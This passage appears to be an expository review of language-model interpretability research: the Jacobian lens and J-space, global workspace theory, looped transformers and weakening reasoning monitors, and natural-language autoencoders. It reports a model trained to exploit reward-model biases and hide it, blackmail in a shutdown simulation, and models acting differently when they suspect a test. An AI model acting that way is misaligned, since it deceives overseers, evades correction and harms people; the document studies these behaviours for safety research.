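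Nanda considers whether a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might reach "Paris" without first identifying France, by combining a general "Frenchness" with a tendency to name capitals. He thinks the difference in depth is evidence against this for Claude. But when his team repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions this weaker model could answer were too easy to need two steps. So there is good evidence of a separate step in the Claude models, but not yet in Qwen.

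Other swaps changed a rhyme the model had planned and a decision about what to do next. In the decision test, the prompt contained a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, then a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and a request to repeat or switch. At the end of the prompt, the list contained words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both cases. Nanda found this test particularly convincing because he saw no reason for a state at the final full stop to encode "switch" if the model were only predicting the next token.

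To test whether the J-space also matters more than the rest of an activation, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without using the lens. For the naming test, for example, they recorded the activation just before Sonnet 4.5 responded to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each representation into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

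| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: replacement among the top five words | Two-step questions: top answer fits the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the new representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part typically made up only 6–7% of a representation in the naming test and roughly 10–15% in the test with two-step questions, but it accounted for most of the effect. The remainder had some effect, mainly because later layers used it to put the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, little of the remainder's effect was left. The J-space part's large effect is not very surprising in the naming test, since the researchers had chosen J-lens vectors for their influence on words. The method did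 not guarantee the same result for two-step questions, where the model does not say the intermediate word.

### Concepts in the background

People can keep a word in mind while they talk about something else. To look for something similar in Sonnet 4.5, the researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Partway through "crookedly", the list contained "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words such as "imagine" and "focused". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the list contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and finally "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

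The target concepts almost never appeared on the list when the prompt did not mention them. They appeared more often when the model was told to ignore them, and more often still when it was told to think about them. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. But the results are weak evidence that models deliberately control what they represent, because merely mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as an instruction to focus on it. Mention cannot explain "seven", which was not in the prompt. But the model did not need the seven for anything it wrote, so the copying test does not show that the model used it.

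A longer calculation gives evidence that Opus 4.5 uses numbers it doesn't write. The model correctly continues "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens's list, 21 reaches the top first, 42 follows in later layers, and 49 reaches it only near the end. In experiments that changed the activations directly, each number mattered at about the depth where the lens showed it. Nanda's team failed to reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen, but Nanda says that mistakes in their experiment or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain this.

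### Which tasks depend on the J-space

The researchers also tested whether a single concept could serve several purposes, which would suggest that it belongs to the whole system. They gave the model sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap in each, from the concept "France" to the concept "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

The swap produced the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question for each. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. It usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may have represented numbers in some other way. The results show that some concepts in the J-space are available for several uses, but not that all of them are.

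Some tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The same pattern held across eight passages.

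"Spanish" was on the list in all four tasks, but only two of them depended on it. A word's presence on the list is therefore not enough to show that the model is using the concept for its current task. The continuation also shows that the model has another representation of the language, which the swap did not change.

The researchers found a similar division with line lengths. A model that continues text with short lines has to keep track of roughly how many characters each line contains. The count did not appear in the J-space while the model did this, but it did appear when the researchers asked for it. In one example the model answered 46, and a swap from numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed "F" to "S", although the model never wrote a number. The swap did not change where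 the model broke its lines.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that do not need the J-space "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought. They also suggest defining automatic processing in language models as processing that does not depend on the J-space. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks do not need the J-space. The claim is worth testing only for tasks that researchers have first classified as automatic by some other criterion.

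A broader experiment removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers. It spared words that the model was about to output, to target mainly internal reasoning. In its heaviest form, removal reduced performance on two-step questions almost to zero. It had little effect on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, or extracting answers from a passage. Performance fell sharply on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions. On the first three, the altered Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The trivia result counts against the idea that recalling simple facts is automatic.

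Removal hurt performance on grade-school mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. According to the researchers, this is because writing down intermediate results reduces the need to carry them in the activations.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has a label only for concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. When a model represents a web page as possibly containing a "prompt injection", hidden text meant to manipulate it, the lens shows the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and the researchers have to put them together. Other concepts may not show up at all. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, point out that a model might have one representation for a sheepdog, or separate ones for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens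 to. The vocabulary instead has separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", the French word for dog.

The model's vocabulary strongly affects what the lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary has single entries for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team found that the lens showed such phrases when Qwen processed ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. Preliminary experiments suggested that the phrases also helped Qwen settle on an interpretation. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that the lens cannot show.

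The list also leaves out the relations between concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents a spider with eight legs or eight spiders with legs. Such a list is not a thought in Frege's sense, since it cannot be true or false. The swaps suggest that the model does combine the concepts in ways that the lens does not reveal, since "spider" has to play a different role from "legs" to produce the answer 8.

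The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and the lens shows little of interest in roughly the first third of the layers. They do not know whether there is nothing to find in those layers or the lens fails there. They also cannot explain how a concept gets into the J-space. Nanda expects the lens to miss important content and produce many false alarms, so he recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

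Even so, Nanda was convinced by the main claim, that Claude has something like a working memory for the intermediate steps of a computation. He had already suspected this because a model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to represent the seven somewhere, and if many parts of the network can use it, a common format is more efficient than a separate one for each. His team's results on Qwen were mixed. They found a weak effect when they swapped items the model was about to name, and had moderate success with the copying test. They also reproduced the result that swapping an English concept can change an answer in another language, but the rhyme test failed.

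### Global workspace theory

Gurnee and colleagues designed their experiments around global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars originated. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Some information enters a small shared workspace, which makes it available to all these processes at once. A person can then talk about it, reason with it and use it to decide what to do. The French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version in which neurons with long connections across the brain provide the workspace.

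The J-space has several features that the theory predicts. It holds coherent content only in the middle layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Its capacity is also limited. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, but many of them are near-synonyms or closely related words. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only around six of the words it had already read were in the J-space at any point. In at least part of the middle range, the next layer typically amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, which would help many later processes pick them up.

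Another prediction concerns what Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. When people see something so faint that they only just notice it, brain activity does not settle halfway between seeing and not seeing. It tips one way or the other. To look for this in a model, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

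Here e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two countries, and α sets the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly as α increased. In layers from about 38% of the way through the network onward, they stayed close to those for one country and then switched sharply to those for the other.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They argue that a conscious machine would need two abilities. The first is global availability, which means selecting information and using it flexibly, and they think the J-space provides it. The second is self-monitoring, which includes detecting one's own errors and knowing what one does not know. They see only preliminary signs of this, such as "damn" appearing on the list after the model was told not to think about a concept and the concept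 appeared anyway.

One proposed test, taken from research on people, led to an experiment with passages that hint at a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from early layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. So even within the J-space, a concept can serve different functions in different layers.

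Dehaene and Naccache think Claude still differs greatly from people. The human workspace keeps itself active through loops in the brain, whereas a standard transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Claude has no body that gives it pleasure or pain, and conversations do not change its weights, so it forms no lasting memories of them. They add that its attention mechanism can reach any earlier token, which probably gives Claude a very different relation to time.

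Butlin and his co-authors are more cautious about the word "workspace" and separate three claims. The weakest is that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control which content enters and what effects that content has. The strongest adds that the stream connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes. They think the experiments strongly support the first claim and give some signs of the second, but they find little evidence of separate modules in language models. They also warn that J-lens vectors may have similar effects partly because researchers selected them all for their influence on later words.

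The weakest claim is enough to show that a model computes with concepts it does not write. If the representations also formed a unified stream, it would be easier to argue that their content belongs to the model as a whole.

### Access without experience?

In 1995, Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Block worried that scientists who asked people what they had seen were measuring access and mistaking it for experience. People might have experiences they cannot report, perhaps because they forget them too quickly.

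The J-space experiments are about access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience. Butlin and his co-authors call the experiments the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models so far from research on the models' internal mechanisms, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences. Global workspace theory grew out of comparisons between conscious and unconscious states in people, who are all alive and have bodies. If life or a body is also necessary for experience, those comparisons would not have revealed it.

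Dehaene and Naccache think the separate question about experience will dissolve once scientists understand access in enough detail. They suspect that people who insist on the question believe in a missing ingredient that only biological brains have. They also expect some critics to argue that the theory must be wrong because Claude has a workspace but obviously has no experiences. That argument assumes that Claude has no experiences, which is part of what is in dispute.

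In one experiment, removing J-space content made models' descriptions of their own stream of consciousness flatter and more mechanical. It had the same effect on their descriptions of what another person was feeling, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to help models write about experience in general, which explains the first result without assuming that models have experiences.

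If only conscious subjects have content of their own, as some philosophers think, the experiments leave open whether artificial systems can hold private content. The experiments are harder to reconcile with the claim that a model only associates words in its input with words in its output, because in Claude, at least, some intermediate steps correspond to concepts that appear in neither.

### Reasoning that bypasses text

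A standard transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps in a row it can carry out before producing a token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes how models get around this limit by writing intermediate results in their chain of thought. They write these results one sampled token at a time, and each token carries far less information than the activations that produced it.

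In a continuous-thought model, the software feeds a vector from the end of the network back in as the next input without first turning it into a token. The model can repeat this several times before it writes anything. A result from the last layer can therefore return to the first in full. Since the vectors are not sampled text, anything they represent is unexpressed. Nanda warns that the lens might stop working on such models, because long training could make their vectors drift away from directions that correspond to words.

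A related design, the looped transformer (also called recurrent depth), sends information through the same layers several times before producing a token. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes Google research in which a network of k layers used L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary network of k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. Looping adds steps of computation without adding weights. It also provides some of the recurrence that Dehaene and Naccache find lacking in standard transformers, although repeating a block of layers a few times is very different from the continuous activity of a brain.

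Recurrent depth became a public controversy in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra and that this could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the longest chain of computation in the company's leading models, including Astra, was at most about twice as long as in GPT-4. If so, any looping in Astra adds a modest number of silent steps for each token and does not allow the model to reason indefinitely without writing.

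Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did. OpenAI acknowledges this but says it was not intentional, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping is the cause, in an essay translated into Chinese in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less working text. In OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning. OpenAI admits in its documentation for Astra that the model's written reasoning has become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause.

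Pachocki also expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring. In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, he calls such monitoring fragile and says the trend does not depend on changes in architecture. Findings from late 2026 support him. The UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI researchers found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A short or empty chain of thought is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model reached its answer without intermediate steps.

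## Whether decoded content belongs to the system or to the reader

The less a model writes down, the more researchers have to rely on tools that read its activations, and these tools can mislead them. Suppose a decoder, a program that turns activations into labels or text, produces "lantern" from a chatbot's activations during the guessing game. The chatbot may have chosen that word and go on to use it. Or the activations may contain a trace of the word that nothing else in the network depends on. Or the decoder may have supplied the word, and would produce "lantern" for almost any conversation about secret words.

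### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is the simplest kind of decoder. If it accurately predicts the part of speech of each word, the network seems to represent parts of speech. But a powerful probe may compute the answer itself, which was the worry about the Othello probes. The decoder could even be another language model. The activations at the first layer identify every word of the text, so such a decoder could infer from them almost anything a reader could infer from the text, even if the original network never computed it.

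In 2019, the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. Researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "lantern" might always count as a verb and "quickly" as a noun. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

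Suppose a large probe gets 97% of the real labels right and 92% of the random ones, while a small probe gets 96% and 70%. Selectivity is then 5 points for the large probe and 26 for the small one. The small probe gives better evidence about the network despite its slightly lower accuracy, because the large one does nearly as well on labels that have nothing to do with the network.

Researchers can also train the same kind of probe on a network that has the same design but random weights, as Li and colleagues did with Othello. Their untrained network had learned nothing about the game, so its probes' accuracy of about 75% must come from what the probes themselves learned and from information about the moves that passes through the random weights. Training the network raised accuracy by about 23 points, which eliminated more than nine-tenths of the errors.

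A network can pass both checks and still not use the information in its current task. For example, when researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in a Claude model's activations, the model kept writing in Spanish.

Some errors come from the way researchers build a decoder. For example, the Jacobian lens lists stray words, partly because, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, its averaging gives equal weight to positions in a text that contribute mostly noise. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each, largely discards the clusters that give poor readings, and then filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. Such tests need questions whose intermediate steps researchers already know, so they are less informative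 about concepts that nobody expected to find. A filter might remove some of those concepts along with the noise.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question its designers chose, and the Jacobian lens gives only single words. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a decoder that describes an activation in whole paragraphs. The method starts with two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word's vector and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, training aims to minimise

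L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. Training leaves the model under study unchanged. It adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce this distance and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match.

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

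Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a score of 1 is perfect.

At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and paired with activations from the same texts. This brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. Even the best decoders left about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

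A high score does not guarantee a true description, because the formula doesn't require descriptions to be true or even in English. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the preliminary training, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. To check the finished decoders for hidden codes, the researchers reworded descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But a false sentence can also carry information. If an activation encodes that a text is about Korean history, naming the wrong Korean king may help the reconstructor almost as much as naming the right one.

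The preliminary training also influences how the descriptions sound. The researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each text, and they acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". The essay *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that the descriptions therefore resemble an inner monologue partly because of Opus. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point, which helps preserve this style. A phrase such as "this feels like" is therefore poor evidence that the model under study feels anything or has an inner voice.

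The verbaliser may contribute facts as well as style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their decoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. It had learned from fake documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. It exploited these biases and concealed that it did so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated investigators that had not seen the data that instilled this motive identified it in 12–15% of attempts with the decoder and less than 3% without it.

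Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the decoder's training texts never mentioned it. The decoder had started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it could have supplied the name from its own weights. But a decoder for a later layer mentioned particular biases and not reward models in general. If both decoders started with the same weights, their outputs must also have depended on the activations they received.

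Other researchers train decoders to answer questions about an activation. This is convenient, but the question can give the decoder a hint. If someone asks whether a model takes its user for a Russian speaker, the decoder may answer yes because the question suggests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of these decoders and found that rewording a question could change their scores by 10%. When one was asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason involving memorable brand names. A decoder that receives no question gets no such hint, but it can still invent things.

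### Planned rhymes and replies in Russian

Decoded content is more plausibly the model's own if it leads to predictions that researchers can test without the decoder. One such test involves rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it begins the line that will contain them. For example, the word "rabbit" is already active at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it."

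Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6, and their decoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and put both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gives a direction:

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

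Adding enough of this direction to the model's activation at the line break stopped its next line from ending in "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, with a decoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. Opus may store much of its plan at another layer or spread it over several words, or the rebuilt activation may be too inaccurate to replace the original.

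An edit full of the word "mouse" may have merely made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoder's descriptions and steered the model with the resulting direction. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. The edit named no number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the model's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

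Even a successful edit supports only part of a description. The description that mentioned the rabbit also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", as if quoting the prompt, but the prompt doesn't contain that phrase. The rhyme experiment is evidence that something in the activation corresponds to "rabbit" and affects the next line, but it isn't evidence that anything there corresponds to the jacket.

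The decoder also helped to explain a fault in early training versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English messages in another language. One user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The decoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the reply was still in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch. In all five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

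The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of the other language. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had mistakenly translated a user's message in the training data into English without translating the reply. They searched the data and found examples of this.

Finding the faulty data is strong evidence that the decoder had detected something real, because the researchers could check the data without using the decoder. The evidence supports the mentions of Russian better than the story about the user's native language. A model trained on such examples might have learned to reply in Russian to certain kinds of message without representing anything about the user. Researchers could test the story by checking whether the same state also affects the model's guesses about where the user grew up.

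### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the decoder's false statements confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the statements that it could check against the original text. A substantial share of these were false, and this share stayed roughly level throughout training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. Further training on the same goal may therefore not solve the problem.

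The decoder was right about a text's theme more often than about details such as names and supposed quotations. It said correctly that one text was about Korean historical records, but also mentioned a Korean source that the text did not contain. Most of its false statements were similarly related to the text.

The researchers looked for ways to tell true statements in a description from false ones. Deleting true statements worsened the rebuilt activation more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to settle individual cases. True statements were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, so the researchers trust a repeated theme more than a detail that appears once. Anthropic gives similar advice and recommends confirming findings by independent methods.

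Repetition is weaker evidence for a statement about what the model is thinking. Neighbouring activations share most of their context, and the same verbaliser describes them all. If it tends to wrongly report suspicion in a certain kind of scene, it may repeat the error at every word. Researchers can check names and quotations against the text, but they have no comparable record of a model's thoughts.

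A reader can misinterpret even an accurate decoding. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The decoder's descriptions referred to deception, which could suggest that the model had planned to mislead the user. But these references appeared only at the reported answer, not before it, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed a discrepancy rather than planned a deception. Another method showed that the model had worked out its own answer before using the tool and had relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

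In a similar test, the Jacobian lens listed "hiding" before the tool returned anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes this to the instructions, which told the model that tool calls were private. Someone who saw only the word "hiding" might have thought the model intended to hide something.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced versions of the decoder for two open models on the interpretability website Neuronpedia. They warned users about confabulation and asked other researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game. A decoder that did well on names and themes could still describe reasoning poorly, so a good test would need cases where researchers know what a model is computing.

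### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Developers use simulations to test how a model behaves in situations too dangerous to try for real. In one simulation, a model with access to emails discovers that someone who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour may not show how it would act in a real situation. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. In some cases where Opus 4.6 did not, the decoder produced statements such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

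Nobody can check such a statement against the text, because any suspicion the model has doesn't appear there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether the decoder's descriptions changed accordingly. They took 50 random words from each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if the description of any of them mentioned a test. This makes false alarms more likely. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

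They therefore needed ordinary use for comparison. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from people working with Anthropic's coding tool counted as suspicious, and both were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test problems, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test for destructive actions while coding and 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real chats.

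The researchers also asked Claude to make test questions more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On each of eleven tests, suspicion fell or stayed the same, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Neither comparison can distinguish a model's suspicion that it is being tested from the format of the problem. Test questions often have a recognizable format, and a decoder may detect it and describe it as awareness of a test, even if the model infers nothing from it. Some of the descriptions counted as suspicious did little more than identify the format. Rewriting the problem removes both the format and any suspicion, so it cannot show which one the decoder detected.

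In their other check, the researchers changed the activations directly. They recorded the difference between the model's activations when a prompt said it was being tested and when a similar prompt did not. Adding this difference to the activations raised the measured suspicion on all six tests they tried, and subtracting the difference lowered it. This shows that the decoder responds to information about testing inside the model, but not that this information normally affects the model's behavior.

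The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it detected less than the model expressed in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 words of a long response. But the decoder's descriptions did not mention suspicion even for words right next to the written statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their method can detect unspoken suspicion and is useful for comparing tests, but that a rate of 20% does not mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

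The Jacobian lens team came closer to showing that a model uses such a state. On the blackmail test, the lens lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt. The researchers chose about thirty words or parts of words related to artificial situations and removed their directions from the model's middle layers. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change and in 13 of 180 after it. In most of the altered runs, it still refused and gave ethical reasons.

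This is much better evidence of use, because removing the state changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. But since Sonnet usually wrote that it suspected a test, the experiment does not confirm what the decoder found in Opus, where the suspicion was unspoken. The directions for "fictional" and "experiment" probably also do other things, so removing them may have affected more than suspicion. A stronger experiment would use only runs where the model wrote nothing about being tested, remove the suspicion a decoder had found, and check whether the model's behaviour changed.

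*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. It judges that these tools can catch problems that reading a model's output would miss, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

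### What a decoder can be wrong about

Representational realists think a state has content whether or not anyone decodes it, so they can distinguish a decoder's errors from the model's own. The invented white jacket is the decoder's error. The replies in Russian may come from the model's error. If the model did represent an English-speaking user as Russian, the decoder was right about the model, and the model was wrong about the user. Of the realists' three conditions, the planned rhyme does well on information and use, while Opus's unspoken suspicion so far has good support only on information.

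An interpretationist such as Dennett would ask instead which description best predicts what the model will do. The jacket does not help predict this, so it is not part of the best interpretation. Suspicion is harder to classify. "The model suspects a test" and "the model has recognised an exam format" predict different behaviour only in certain cases, such as a real emergency that looks like an exam question. If the model behaved inconsistently even then, Dennett could say that there is no fact about which description is correct, whereas a realist would keep looking for one in the activations.

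Researchers can check a decoder's descriptions against outside evidence even if it was trained without true descriptions to copy. The verbaliser and the reconstructor learned together, so their agreement about what a description means provides little independent confirmation. But researchers can compare the reconstructor's output with the original activation, and test the description through experiments on the model's behaviour. Wittgenstein's diarist had no such checks, and so could not distinguish using a sign correctly from only seeming to. The comparison with the diary would apply only to a description that no possible evidence about the model could count against.

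Searle and the phenomenal theorists would say that not even "rabbit" is the model's own content. They can still distinguish good decoders from bad ones, just as we can distinguish a correct count of a tree's rings from a miscount even though the tree has no thoughts about its age. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could add that the decoder describes activations in English only because its makers trained it to, and that other interpretations would fit equally well. The rhyme experiment makes the claim about other interpretations harder to maintain, since the researchers could not have used an interpretation unconnected to the word "mouse" to work out which edit to make. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the experiment connects the activation only with the word, not with mice.

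On the role-play view, a decoder's output could be accurate and still describe a character rather than the model. Sonnet had to continue a story in which an assistant faces a shutdown, and Sonnet's activations might record that this assistant suspects a trick. Removing that record would then change how the character acts. The blackmail experiment cannot rule this out, because it would give the same result whether the suspicion belonged to the model or to the character.

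## What a model knows or stores but does not say

A planned rhyme or a suspicion of being tested exists temporarily, in the activations for a particular text. But the weights must somehow store what the model has learned about lanterns or Paris, even while a user asks for help with a spreadsheet.

People also have lasting states, such as beliefs, that they may never express. Anna may never say that lanterns give light, but most people would still say she believes it, because she could draw on it when needed, for example by looking for a lantern when the power failed. If a model can draw on a fact in its weights in the same way, it hardly matters that nobody has asked about it. To decide whether the model believes the fact, an interpretationist would need to know only how it would answer and act. A representational realist would also want to find something in the model that carries the fact.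 This is harder in the weights than in the activations, because the network may spread one fact over many weights that also help to store others.

The case is less clear when a model's weights seem to contain the right answer but the model gives a wrong one even when asked.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. A single reply is a poor measure of what a model knows, since it can change when the user rewords the question or the software samples again. They therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question,

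K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

If K is 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. One is the probability that the model would generate the answer. Another is the probability that it would reply "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe. The researchers trained the probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the model's activations after it had read a question and a possible answer. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

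They used about 1,700 questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it had not come up, and had another language model grade the sampled answers. The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and question type. Its lead over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

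One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
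| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

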